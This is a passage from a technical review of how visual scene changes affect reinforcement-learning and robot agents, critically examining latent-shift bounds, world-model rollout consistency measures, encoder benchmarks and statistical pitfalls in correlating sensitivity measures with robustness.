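Lyu and colleagues conclude that the key to a small loss is a small latent shift ϱ, which they say is the only quantity in the bound that a designer can control. The bound doesn't support so strong a claim, because a designer can also control L_π, as they acknowledge when they suggest training smoother policies. Also, halving every latent halves ϱ but doubles L_π, leaving the agent's behaviour unchanged.

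If ϱ is 0 and nothing else has changed, the agent acts as it did in training and loses no reward. But an upper bound can't establish that a large ϱ causes a loss, as the shift along z₂ in the cart example shows, or that reducing ϱ reduces the loss. An agent whose encoder has a bound of 50 could lose nothing, while one whose encoder has a bound of 5 could lose 5.

The comparison of algorithms can't fill this gap, because the six differ in their training images, losses and encoders. A more direct test would change the latent itself. In a simulator, one can render each state with both clean and altered scenery, give the policy the altered latent, and restore the clean values only along the directions to which the policy is most sensitive. If the return recovers, and restoring the clean values along the same number of random directions doesn't help, movement along the sensitive directions caused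 the drop in return.

### Errors that grow inside a learned model

Some agents plan with a dynamics model F, a network that predicts the next latent from the current latent and an action. The encoder and F together are called a world model. Feeding each prediction back into F produces a rollout, an imagined future for a given sequence of actions. An error in the first latent can grow or shrink at every step of the rollout.

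Fang and colleagues analysed these errors for agents of the Dreamer family, which train their policies on rollouts. They treat the latent as a random process in continuous time, with an encoder error of size ε at each moment, and show that

expected loss with errors = expected loss without errors + R + terms of order ε³

When the errors have no systematic direction (zero drift), R includes a term that depends on the curvature of the loss. In one dimension, if the loss near its minimum is ½cx² and the error is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, the average loss rises by 0.005c. Training with such errors therefore favours solutions with a small c, where errors raise the loss less. Errors with a systematic direction add a bias that can undo this benefit and make learning unstable.

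If a model carries every error forward unchanged, 100 independent errors of size 0.1 and random sign typically add up to about 1, while 100 errors of that size with the same sign add up to 10. Noise that changes in every frame may produce errors that behave like the independent ones. A red wall pushes the latent in a similar direction at each step, so its errors add up more like those with the same sign.

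Fang and colleagues support the idea that moderate errors help by comparing agents trained with different batch sizes, since small batches make the training gradients noisier. They report returns on rotated or partly masked images, where batches of 32 did best in five of six conditions. In one of these, the return was 655, compared with 217 for batches of 8 and 120 for batches of 64. This is only an analogy, because noise in the gradients isn't noise in the latent, and changing the batch size also changes other aspects of training. The evidence is stronger for their remedy, a penalty on the Jacobian of the dynamics model. It includes the gains under noise described earlier and more accurate predictions over long horizons.

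### Comparing two rollouts under the same actions

An and colleagues measure the growth of an error directly. They encode a clean history of images and a perturbed copy, roll both latents forward with the same actions, and compare the predictions. If ẑₖ and z̃ₖ are the two predictions after k steps, their action-conditioned predictive consistency over H steps is

ACPC = √((1/H) Σₖ ‖ẑₖ − z̃ₖ‖²)

A low ACPC means high consistency, despite the name. For two steps with distances of 0.3 and 0.4, ACPC is 0.35. Most of the experiments use eight steps and the robot's recorded actions.

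ACPC limits how much a perturbation can change prediction error, because by the triangle inequality the two rollouts' distances from the true future can differ by at most ACPC. If the clean rollout is 1.0 from the true future and ACPC is 0.3, the perturbed rollout is between 0.7 and 1.3 from it. Unlike the bounds above, this one needs no Lipschitz constants and holds for each pair of images separately. But it limits only the change in error, so ACPC can be zero even when both predictions are poor.

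A similar argument applies to choosing a plan. The planner scores each candidate sequence of actions by its cost, the squared distance between the final predicted latent x and the latent g of a goal image. If a perturbation moves x by r to x̃, the cost changes by at most

b = r(‖x − g‖ + ‖x̃ − g‖)

The best plan stays the best if its cost is lower than every rival's by more than the sum of the two plans' values of b. Suppose the perturbation moves every final prediction by 0.1. The best plan ends at a distance of 1.0 from the goal, so its cost is 1.0 and its b is at most 0.21. A rival that ends at 1.3 has a cost of 1.69 and a b of at most 0.27. The gap of 0.69 between their costs exceeds 0.48, the sum of the two bounds, so the perturbation can't reverse their order. If the rival ends at 1.1 instead, its cost is 1.21, and the gap of 0.21 is too small to guarantee this. A perturbation that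 can't change which plan is best when one is clearly ahead may therefore change it when two plans have similar costs.

An and colleagues tested these ideas mainly on LeWM, a world model that learns to predict latents without reconstructing images. The four tasks were moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), pushing a T-shaped block (PushT), reaching with an arm (Reacher) and handling a cube (Cube). They fitted regressions to predict how much image noise changed the rollout's error. The baseline regression used one-step ACPC, the strength of the noise, and the distance between the encoder's latents. Adding eight-step ACPC lowered the regression's error by 56 per cent. Eight-step ACPC also did 51 per cent better than the best of three controls, which ran the same eight-step rollouts with zeroed, shuffled or borrowed actions. The improvement appeared in all 12 combinations of task and training run.

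ACPC and the change in error were bound to be related to some extent, because the change in error can never exceed ACPC. The comparison with the controls is more informative because it indicates that the result depends on the actions, not just on the length of the rollout. A second regression predicted how much worse the plan chosen from a noisy history scores when the model evaluates it from the clean history. Adding five-step ACPC reduced this regression's error by 15 per cent. Both results concern the model's own predictions and costs, not whether the robot succeeded.

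### The joint Jacobian of encoder and rollout

For weak noise, ACPC has a simple connection to the Jacobian. If J_φ is the Jacobian of the encoder and J_G that of the rollout with respect to its starting latent, independent pixel noise with standard deviation σ gives

E[ACPC²] ≈ σ²‖J_GJ_φ‖_F²

Measuring the joint response requires multiplying the encoder's and rollout's Jacobians before taking the norm, because a rollout can amplify changes in some latent directions and shrink them in others. Suppose a rollout triples errors in z₁ and shrinks errors in z₂ to a tenth. If one encoder responds to a bright pixel by moving z₁ by 1 and another responds by moving z₂ by 1, their Jacobians have the same norm, but their joint responses are 3 and 0.1.

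A case study on PushT suggests that rollouts magnify errors. For each of 128 histories, An and colleagues divided the largest latent movement among 18 noisy copies by the distance to the nearest other clean history. The median ratio was 1.41 at the encoder and 1.86 after eight predicted steps. For a model trained on noisy images, the ratio was far lower but still nearly doubled over the rollout, from 0.10 to 0.19.

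An and colleagues describe a whole model with two numbers. For the invariance radius (IR), they divide ACPC by the latent's typical movement between consecutive clean frames, average over noise draws, and take the 90th percentile across histories. For the separation rate (SR), they compare each history with a nearby one whose recorded state has a different label, and measure how often the two rollouts end up further apart than IR plus a margin of 0.1. A robust model should have a low IR and a high SR. The collapsed two-room model described earlier had an IR of 0.048, but its SR was 0.066, compared with at least 0.967 for the other three versions.

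The next table shows the effect of training on noisy images. Success rates are from tests with noise of standard deviation 0.08. For each task, the noise-trained model is the one with the best training noise level. IR is relative to the model trained without noise.

| Task | Success without noise training | Success with it | Relative IR with it | SR without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 68.8% | 97.1% | 0.07 | 0.11 and 0.98 |
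| PushT | 7.2% | 86.8% | 0.11 | 0.28 and 1.00 |
| Reacher | 18.2% | 83.3% | 0.03 | 0.37 and 0.99 |
| Cube | 43.1% | 66.0% | 0.26 | 0.07 and 0.98 |

Success, IR and SR all improved, but they aren't three independent signs of robustness. SR rose mainly because IR fell, while the distances between different states hardly changed. On Reacher, noise training also raised success on clean images, from 59.2 to at least 76 per cent, so part of the gain in success there doesn't reflect robustness.

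SR also depends on how one labels the states. The TwoRoom label records only which half of the data the agent's horizontal position belongs to, so a model that had lost the vertical position could still score well.

### Separating the effect of actions from the effect of noise

A planner compares the predicted results of different actions, so a perturbation matters most when it moves the predictions as far as a change of action does. *AVL-JEPA* measures both movements. From one clean image, the model predicts the change in the latent, Δẑ, for each of 12 action sequences. The action spread D_act is the average distance between these changes over all pairs of sequences. The model then predicts the 12 changes again from a noisy image, and the perturbation drift D_nuis is the average distance between the noisy and clean predictions for the same sequence. The ratio D_act/D_nuis should be high.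 Like the earlier ratios of distances, it corrects for scale, so a collapsed model doesn't score well just because its drift is small.

The paper's method trains LeWM in two stages. In the first, an extra network learns to identify the actions from the change in the latent, which discourages the encoder from discarding the actions' effects. In the second, the model learns to predict clean future latents from noisy images, while the extra network is frozen but its loss still applies. The measurements below come from 100 states with noise of standard deviation 0.05. "Same choice" is how often the same sequence had the largest predicted change with and without noise.

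| Task | Training | D_nuis | D_act/D_nuis | Same choice | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 8.9 | 2.2 | 58% | 83.3% |
| TwoRoom | First stage only | 10.1 | 2.0 | 60% | 90.8% |
| TwoRoom | Both stages | 6.8 | 2.9 | 76% | 92.0% |
| PushT | LeWM | 6.15 | 2.35 | 45.3% | 65.3% |
| PushT | First stage only | 3.60 | 7.21 | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| PushT | Both stages | 1.07 | 19.23 | 93.0% | 95.3% |

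On PushT, the ratio and the success rate rise together. On TwoRoom, the first stage increased the drift and slightly worsened the ratio, yet success under noise rose by 7.5 points. Success on clean images also rose, from 88.4 to 92.8 per cent, so the model probably got better at the task without becoming more stable. The ratio is also a poor guide to success under stronger noise. When the standard deviation of the noise doubled to 0.10, success on PushT after the first stage alone fell to 10.0 per cent. Plain LeWM reached 15.3 per cent, although its ratio at the lower noise level was only a third as high. With both stages, success was 81.5 per cent. A model trained on noisy images without the action loss reached 31.3 per cent, which suggests that the action loss matters on this task. On Reacher, though, that model did better than the full method, at 84.0 against 78.2 per cent. All of these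 comparisons use two training runs per model.

D_nuis may also miss a perturbation that shifts the current and predicted latents by the same vector. Δẑ is the predicted latent minus the current one, so if the noisy prediction starts from the noisy latent, the shift cancels out and D_nuis is 0. The full shift would still appear when a planner compares the predicted latent with a clean goal. ACPC would detect the shift because it compares the predicted latents themselves.

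*AVL-JEPA* also includes an intervention, which the upper bounds lack. The researchers ran the 12 sequences in the simulator to find which one moved the agent furthest, and scored each model by how far its own choice fell short, as a fraction of that movement. In TwoRoom, this shortfall was 0.152 for LeWM and 0.061 for the full method. They then removed the directions in which the models' predictions varied most. Removing five such directions raised the full method's shortfall by 0.061, whereas removing random directions raised it by less than 0.015. For LeWM, removing 20 directions lowered the shortfall by 0.042. The largest variations in LeWM's predictions apparently made its choices worse, while those in the full method's predictions carried information about what the actions do. The test covers only the size of the movement, but a planner also needs its direction.

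### Too little response to actions

A penalty that shrinks every derivative of the dynamics model would make rollouts more stable but less responsive to the actions. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, show why this is dangerous. They measure control sensitivity as the Frobenius norm of ∂F(z, u)/∂u, where F(z, u) is the predicted next latent and u is the action, which they call the control.

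Their example is a vehicle that moves at constant speed, steers around an obstacle and receives images from above. They trained a world model, DreamerV3, on trajectories without collisions. The data included many positions near the obstacle but little variety in steering there, because other ways of steering would have led to a crash. The model's control sensitivity was low near the obstacle, although in the real dynamics steering turns the vehicle equally well everywhere.

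To check that the model caused the problem, Yu and colleagues changed the steering and compared how far the model's predicted latent moved with how far the latent of the image that would actually follow moved. The model underestimated how far the latent moved even for small steering changes, and the gap widened as the changes grew.

The low sensitivity also made a safety check ineffective. Such systems often reject a plan when the predicted transition looks unlike the training data. If the model predicts nearly the same outcome whatever the steering, a fatal turn looks like the safe turn in the recordings. One check measured the distance to the nearest recorded transitions, with a threshold that accepts at least 90 per cent of ordinary ones. Near the obstacle, its average score stayed below the threshold for every steering change tested. A second check measured disagreement among several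 models, which sometimes fell as the steering moved further from the data because the models shared the same fault.

Yu and colleagues give a condition under which this failure is certain. Suppose that changing a recorded control by d moves the true next latent by at least m d and the predicted one by at most L_F d, where L_F is smaller than m. If the prediction for the recorded control was off by ε₀, the new prediction is off by at least (m − L_F)d − ε₀. The check's score can rise by at most K L_F d, where K is the score's Lipschitz constant. With m = 1, L_F = 0.2, ε₀ = 0.05 and K = 1, changing the control by d = 1 gives a prediction error of at least 0.75 but raises the score by at most 0.2. If the recorded control's score was 0.3 below the threshold, the check accepts the new control.

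Their remedy adds a penalty whenever the squared control sensitivity falls below a floor g:

loss = average of max(0, g − ‖∂F/∂u‖_F²)

They apply it only to the recorded transitions that lie closest to others, where the data constrain the model best. They report better detection of unfamiliar transitions and safer planning in obstacle avoidance, manipulation and navigation with a real robot.

A floor on the norm guarantees that the model responds, but not that it responds correctly. A model could meet the floor by predicting a left turn when the vehicle steers right or, if nothing fixes the scale of the latents, by enlarging them. A better test compares the predicted response with the encoded true response, as Yu and colleagues do near the obstacle, but it requires a simulator that can run several actions from the same state. This test still depends on the encoder. If the latent leaves out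 the vehicle's heading, both responses can be small and the model can appear accurate.

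## Testing whether a measure predicts robustness

Each measure described so far covers part of the path from image to reward. Testing whether any of them predicts how well an agent will do in a changed scene requires many agents. A single agent that has an encoder with a low distance ratio and earns a high return in front of a red wall is weak evidence, because it might have done just as well with a more sensitive encoder.

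The test has six steps:

1. Train agents with many different encoders, using several random seeds per method and the same policy network and tasks throughout.
2. Divide the shifts into two groups. Use one, such as new colours and pixel noise, to develop the measure, and hold back the other, such as new videos and camera positions.
3. Compute the measure for every encoder on the same images.
4. Run every agent in the original scenery and under each shift, from the same starting states, and record the returns.
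5. For each shift separately, average over seeds, rank the methods by the measure and by the return, and correlate the two rankings.
6. Fix every detail of the measure and see whether it also predicts the returns under the held-back shifts.

If the aim is to predict robustness to unforeseen changes, the measure in step 6 must still come from the development perturbations, because nobody can compute a latent distance for a change they haven't thought of.

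The usual statistic for step 5 is Spearman's rank correlation. For n encoders, where dᵢ is the difference between encoder i's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Five made-up encoders show how it works:

| Encoder | Distance ratio | Return with the red wall | Rank by ratio | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 800 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.2 | 850 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 600 | 3 | 3 |
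| D | 0.5 | 300 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.8 | 350 | 5 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Even if the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this high would occur about 7 per cent of the time, because 8 of the 120 possible orders produce one.

### Errors that create or hide a correlation

When a measure has no relation to return, ρ still varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five encoders, 0.33 for ten and 0.23 for 20. A study needs about 30 encoders to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Few studies include nearly that many. Lyu and colleagues compared six algorithms, and Luo and colleagues tested 370 task configurations but only seven methods.

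Counting seeds or checkpoints as separate encoders makes the sample look larger than it is. The KSL perturbation test produced 600 encoders, but they came from six methods with five training runs each. A correlation of 0.2 would be overwhelming evidence if all 600 encoders were independent, but it could easily arise by chance among six methods. Comparing seeds can still show whether the less sensitive runs of one method keep more of their return than its other runs.

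Pooling easy and hard shifts can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose a mild colour change moves the latents of three encoders by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their agents earn 850, 900 and 950. A new video moves the same latents by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the agents earn 250, 300 and 350. Under each shift, the encoder whose latent moves furthest has the best agent. Yet the ordinary correlation over all six points is −0.92, because the video both moves the latents further and makes the task harder.

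If researchers test 20 useless measures at the 5 per cent level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Researchers therefore have to choose the measure before they use the held-back shifts.

A measure may also predict return under a shift only because it predicts return in general. One can check this with the partial correlation, which removes the part that clean return explains. If m is the measure, S the return under the shift and C the clean return,

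r(m, S | C) = (r_mS − r_mC r_SC) / √((1 − r_mC²)(1 − r_SC²))

Suppose a stability score correlates at 0.6 with return both with and without the shift, and the two returns correlate with each other at 0.9. The partial correlation between the score and return under the shift, controlling for return without it, is then 0.06/0.35, or about 0.17. The score can be used to predict which agents perform well moderately well, but it provides very little information about which ones withstand the shift.

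Even a sound correlation doesn't establish that reducing sensitivity will improve robustness. Similarly, when Cetin and colleagues trained agents with spectral normalisation, the agents still earned lower returns than those trained with random shifts.

### The floor effect

Removing clean return by dividing by it has its own trap:

| Agent | Clean return | Return under the shift | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
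| Weak | 120 | 110 | 8% |
| Strong | 900 | 600 | 33% |

The weak agent's return falls from 120 to 110 under the shift, and the strong agent's falls from 900 to 600. Judged by the share of return lost, the weak agent looks four times as robust, but the strong one still earns more than five times as much. If a policy that picks actions at random earns 100 on this task, the weak agent scored only 20 points above it before the shift and lost half of that margin. The strong agent lost 300 of its 800-point margin, or 38 per cent, so subtracting the random policy's return reverses the order. The random policy's return should therefore be reported with the clean and shifted returns.

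Wibowo and colleagues took published scores from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that tests agents under visual changes, and calculated the percentage by which each agent's score fell from its level at the end of training. They read the training scores off published learning curves, so the percentage drops are approximate. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for tasks with a simulated robot hand. SGQN, SRM and VRL3 are further methods that learn from images.

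| Method | End of training | Colour, easy and hard | Video, easy and hard | Camera, easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 and 60 | 66 and 56 | 71 and 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 and 32 | 66 and 32 | 73 and 51 |
| SRM | 67 | 59 and 37 | 50 and 34 | 61 and 13 |
| SVEA | 51 | 42 and 23 | 34 and 20 | 42 and 9.9 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1.2 | 61 and 22 |
| CURL | 86 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and – | 61 and 23 |

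CURL and VRL3 perform poorly throughout the colour tests, so their success rates hardly change between the easy and hard ones. Wibowo and colleagues call this "persistent poor performance rather than robustness". Both methods would seem extremely stable to someone who looked only at how much scores vary with difficulty.

Claims about robustness need to specify the shift, as PIE-G's results show. It has the best score under hard colour and video changes, but it falls to 16 per cent under a hard camera change, where SGQN reaches 51 per cent. The five methods with both scores rank in the same order under hard colour and hard video changes, but across all six methods the rank correlation between hard colour and hard camera changes is −0.26. A measure that ranked these methods perfectly for colour changes would not help in choosing one for camera changes, and averaging over the shifts would hide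 this.

A driving task from the same benchmark repeats the pattern of the weak and strong agents. In the hardest weather, DrQ's score fell by about 40 per cent, from 38 in training to 23, while SRM's fell by about 51 per cent, from 92 to 45. DrQ also had the smallest worst-case loss across all the driving tests, which Wibowo and colleagues interpret as greater consistency. That is accurate, but it's a poor reason to choose DrQ for driving in bad weather, because SRM still scored almost twice as high.

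### Fifteen pretrained models on ten manipulation tasks

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to find a measure that predicts robustness. They compared 15 encoders that others had trained on large image or video collections. Ten were vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and weigh the patches against each other using a mechanism called attention. The other five were ResNets, a type of convolutional network. Four of the 15 (R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP) came from projects aimed at robot control.

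The ten tasks, spread across two simulators, included opening a microwave, turning a knob, hammering a nail and fitting a ring onto a peg. Burns and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a small network on top of it to copy ten expert demonstrations. This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, but the question about the encoder is the same. They used two camera angles and three seeds per task, which gave 60 policies per encoder. They tested every policy in the original scene and under ten changes to lighting, textures and clutter. The clutter changes added one, three or nine objects.

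R3M and VIP did very well in the original scenes but lost their advantage when the scenes changed. The best of the four control-oriented encoders ranked only seventh overall, and six of the seven best encoders in the changed scenes were ViTs.

Burns and colleagues then correlated success under shift with four candidate predictors, using both Spearman's ρ and R²:

| Predictor | Relation to success under shift |
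|---|---|
| Success in the original scenes | Positive, with large exceptions |
| Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs | Poor for ViTs |
| Shape bias | Weak for ViTs, strong for ResNets |
| Emergent segmentation | Strong for ViTs by both statistics |

Shape bias is how often a network classifies an image by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. Emergent segmentation is how well a ViT's attention outlines objects without being trained to. Its score is the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the attended region and the true object, divided by the total area they cover together. If the attention covers 120 pixels, the object covers 100 and they share 80, the index is 80/140, or 0.57.

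One exception to the first predictor was a version of MVP whose success fell from 39.86 to 6.63 per cent. Segmentation was a better predictor, and it still worked when Burns and colleagues added more objects to the scene, which might draw attention to the wrong thing. On a real robot trained with 50 demonstrations, they compared MVP with MoCo-v3, which has a high segmentation score. With new lighting and new target positions, MoCo-v3 picked up a screwdriver in four of ten trials and MVP in none. If the two were equally good, MoCo-v3 would get all four successes about 4 per cent of the time, but a single pair of encoders can't confirm a correlation.

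The small number of encoders weakens these results. The segmentation result rests on ten ViTs. Burns and colleagues left five encoders out of the comparisons for ImageNet accuracy and shape bias because they had no published classifier. That left seven ViTs and three ResNets, and three ResNets would fall into a perfect order by chance one time in six. The missing ViTs include the MVP version with the sharp drop, so segmentation may look better than the other measures partly because it was tested on a different set of models. The correlations also use success under shift without correcting for success in the original scenes.

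### What later comparisons found

Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, consider the segmentation finding limited in scope. They compared nine encoders in three simulators and propose instead to predict success from how accurately simple linear readouts recover the simulator's state from an encoder's features. This measure correlated with success much better than segmentation, depth estimation, shape bias or ImageNet accuracy did, and its ranking of the encoders also held for two tasks on a real robot arm.

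This only partly contradicts the claim for segmentation. Dong and colleagues set out to predict success in general, and only one of their simulators has a large gap between training and test scenes. The state they use also includes the lighting and the materials of objects, so recording the lighting raises an encoder's score, though it would count against the encoder in a sensitivity test. A high score may therefore show that an encoder keeps useful information, but not that it discards the rest.

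Measures that predict success in one setting have also failed to do so in others. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) scores encoders on recorded robot data without training a policy. It reports a strong correlation between this score and the success of 14 encoders when policies learned from few demonstrations. With the most demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.236, which is within one standard deviation of chance for 14 encoders. The suggested reason is that a policy with plenty of data can compensate for a weak encoder. In a setting where results varied a lot between seeds, the correlation was between −0.193 and −0.002.

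*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang et al., 2026) has the most careful statistics. It tested 20 encoders on 24 two-armed tasks, using permutation tests corrected for the number of measures tried. It also repeated the analysis leaving out one family of related encoders at a time, because several versions of DINO are not independent evidence. The encoder rankings on its two groups of tasks correlated at only 0.43, and DepthVLM came first on one group and sixteenth on the other. A measure computed in advance therefore has to take the task into account to predict both rankings well.

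Liang and colleagues found that one of the strongest predictors was how well a small network could recover the commanded motion from two frames. But this measure did not identify the best encoder or predict which encoders would gain most from further training. VGGT-Ω and DINOv2 had success rates of 50.0 and 49.4 per cent when frozen, and 76.1 and 51.6 per cent after further training on the task. Liang and colleagues conclude that no statistic is stable enough to replace running the robot.

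When they averaged DINOv2's features over each image before passing them to the policy, success fell from 32.3 to 9.9 per cent. A sensitivity score computed on averaged features is therefore of little use for predicting the robustness of a policy that reads the separate patches.

*Ego Guidance* (2026) trained robot policies to predict the future features of six encoders and tested them under seven shifts. SigLIP2 had the best average, at 76.2 per cent, but DINOv2 led under sensor noise and Qwen-ViT under new lighting and backgrounds. *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (2025) scored 23 encoders by how closely their features for simulated and real images agree, and convolutional networks generally scored higher than ViTs. Burns and colleagues (2023) had found that robots using ViTs were slightly more successful under shift. These results can both be right, because the 2025 study measured invariance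 and Burns and colleagues measured the robot's success.

The rest of the agent can matter as much as the encoder. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) tested agents with frozen encoders in simulated houses at three levels of changed appearance. With DINOv2 features, an agent trained with PPO succeeded in 72, 65 and 66 per cent of trials. With the same features, TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned model, succeeded in 88, 82 and 80 per cent. Any measure of the encoder alone would give both agents the same score, despite this gap. The agents differ in more than planning, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

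### Splitting the latent into stable and changeable parts

Another test is to build an encoder to be invariant and check whether the robot benefits. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the latent into an invariant block and a variant block. Training pushes the invariant block to match across paired images, such as two camera views of the same moment, and lets the variant block differ. Training also requires the two blocks together to predict the next latent.

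Their theory assumes that the underlying factors follow Gaussian dynamics and that prediction has already recovered them up to a rotation. If A is the matrix that carries changeable factors into the invariant block, then

‖A‖_F ≤ √(ε/μ)

where ε is the average squared disagreement of the invariant block across pairs and μ is the average squared change along the direction that varies least. With ε = 0.01 and μ = 0.25, the leak is at most 0.2. If lighting and viewpoint always changed together in the training pairs, some combination of them would never vary, μ would be 0 and there would be no guarantee at all.

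The robot experiments used two simulated tasks, pushing a cube to a goal and picking one up. Policies learned from demonstrations in the original scene and were then tested with the camera turned by 10 degrees, the lights dimmed to 60 per cent, or both. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the cube came within 10 centimetres of the goal, averaged over three seeds.

| Input to the policy | Push: original | Camera | Lighting | Both | Pick: original | Camera | Lighting | Both |
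|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 98.0 | 12.8 | 98.3 | 12.7 | 14.0 | 10.3 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| R3M | 97.7 | 48.0 | 90.7 | 25.8 | 32.0 | 14.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| LeJEPA (no split) | 67.3 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 28.7 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Invariant block | 99.3 | 71.5 | 99.7 | 64.5 | 45.0 | 30.3 | 42.7 | 28.3 |
| Both blocks | 99.3 | 75.3 | 98.3 | 70.2 | 46.3 | 27.7 | 43.3 | 30.3 |

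Success rates on the picking task have a floor of 10 per cent. Several scores are exactly 10.0 with no spread between seeds, and all methods faced the same starting positions. The cube probably starts within 10 centimetres of the goal in ten of the 100 trials, so any policy succeeds in those. Without a correction, the raw-image policy loses 26 per cent of its success rate when the camera changes and the invariant-block policy loses 33 per cent, which makes raw images look more robust. After subtracting 10 from every score, the raw-image policy loses over 90 per cent and the invariant-block policy loses 42 per cent.

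Hua and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly, dividing each block's response to a change of viewpoint by its typical distance between random images. On the picking task, this ratio was 0.18 for the invariant block and 1.51 for the variant block. On the pushing task, the variant block responded 14 times as strongly as the invariant one. Adding the variant block to the policy's input still did not hurt performance under camera changes, which it should have done if low sensitivity were enough to predict robustness. On the pushing task, success was 75.3 per cent with both blocks and 71.5 per cent without the variant block, a difference well within the spread between seeds.

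Removing one part of the training at a time gives better evidence that invariance helps. Without the loss that makes the invariant block match across pairs, the policy that uses this block still pushed the cube to the goal in 98.7 per cent of trials in the original scene, almost the same as with the loss. Under the combined camera and lighting change, removing the loss reduced success from 64.5 to 15.7 per cent. Success in the original scene was high and barely changed, so neither a difference in ordinary performance nor a floor effect explains this gap. However, the training pairs included different camera views, so this is robustness to a familiar kind of change.

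They also intervened on the latent directly, by setting the variant block to zero or adding noise to it. The policy that reads both blocks kept the share of its original success shown in the table. Noise is given in units of each number's standard deviation.

| Change to the variant block | Pushing | Picking |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 93.7% | 61.4% |
| Noise of 0.5 | 99.0% | 87.9% |
| Noise of 1 | 90.2% | 62.2% |
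| Noise of 2 | 44.1% | 29.6% |

The policy that reads only the invariant block kept 99.7 per cent or more throughout. This had to happen, because that policy never receives the altered block, though Hua and colleagues present it as support for their theory. The experiment does show that the other policy uses the variant block, especially for picking, but not that this use is harmful in a changed scene, since random noise can produce latents that no camera angle would. To test that, one could turn the camera and give the policy the variant block from the original view.

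### Detecting a shift is a different task

Latent distances can also be used to detect that the scene has changed, and sensitivity helps with this. An encoder that gives the same latent for the grey wall and the red wall can support a robust policy, but no detector could identify the new colour from its latents. Even a good detector doesn't show which action would be right.

Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, demonstrates the gap with a walker whose torso became three or five times as heavy. This is a change in physics and not in appearance, so it tests the idea of detection more than the visual shifts discussed above. A frozen encoder turned short sequences of images into a vector h, and the detector computed its Mahalanobis distance from ordinary images:

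d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average of the original walker's vectors and Σ describes how they vary in each direction, so a difference counts for more in a direction where they usually vary little. Given one ordinary sequence and one from a heavier walker, the detector assigned the larger distance to the heavier walker's sequence at least 99 per cent of the time. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary sequences, it caught more than 95 per cent of the shifted ones, including sequences with torso weights that Zhao had not used to set up the detector.

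Acting on the alarm was much harder. The agent's return was about 26 out of a possible 1,000 with either of the heavier torsos. Retraining the controller on the new condition lowered its return on the original walker by 20 to 50 points, and a single correction applied everywhere lowered it by 410. Zhao's method leaves the controller unchanged and adds a small learned correction for each known type of shift. It raised the return by 5 to 8 points without a significant loss on the original walker.

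To estimate the uncertainty in those gains, Zhao ran the old and new agents from the same 30 random starts and resampled the 30 differences 10,000 times. With the torso at triple weight, the 95 per cent interval for the first set of starts was 2.1 to 8.6 points, which excludes zero. But a return of 32 still means that the walker can hardly walk. The 30 seeds also vary only the start for one trained controller, so the interval doesn't cover how the result would change if someone trained another.

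One can also measure the distance between whole sets of images. *VANE* (2026) does this for a robot policy with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are latents from training, y and y′ are latents from the test, and k is a similarity that falls with distance. If the two sets have the same distribution, the terms cancel. With 1,000 frames per set, the discrepancy from the training data was 0.348 for tests with one robot, the WidowX, and 0.262 for tests with another, the Google Robot. This ranks the two tests by how unfamiliar their images are to the policy, which need not match how badly it performs on them.

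In Zhao's results, the two do match. For four further changes to the walker, the average latent distance from ordinary images and the return of the unmodified controller were:

| Change | Latent distance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the damping | 9.8 | 976 |
| Friction reduced to 0.2 | 10.0 | 935 |
| Motor gearing reduced to 0.3 | 16.7 | 63 |
| Torso twice as heavy | 18.7 | 40 |

The order is perfect, but four items fall into a given order by chance one time in 24. A simpler explanation than prediction is that the distance may be large because the agent has already failed. A torso's weight is invisible in an image, so it can affect the latent only through how the robot moves, and a walker on the floor looks very different from one in mid-stride. Computing the distance only from frames before the first stumble would show whether it predicts the fall or just reflects it.
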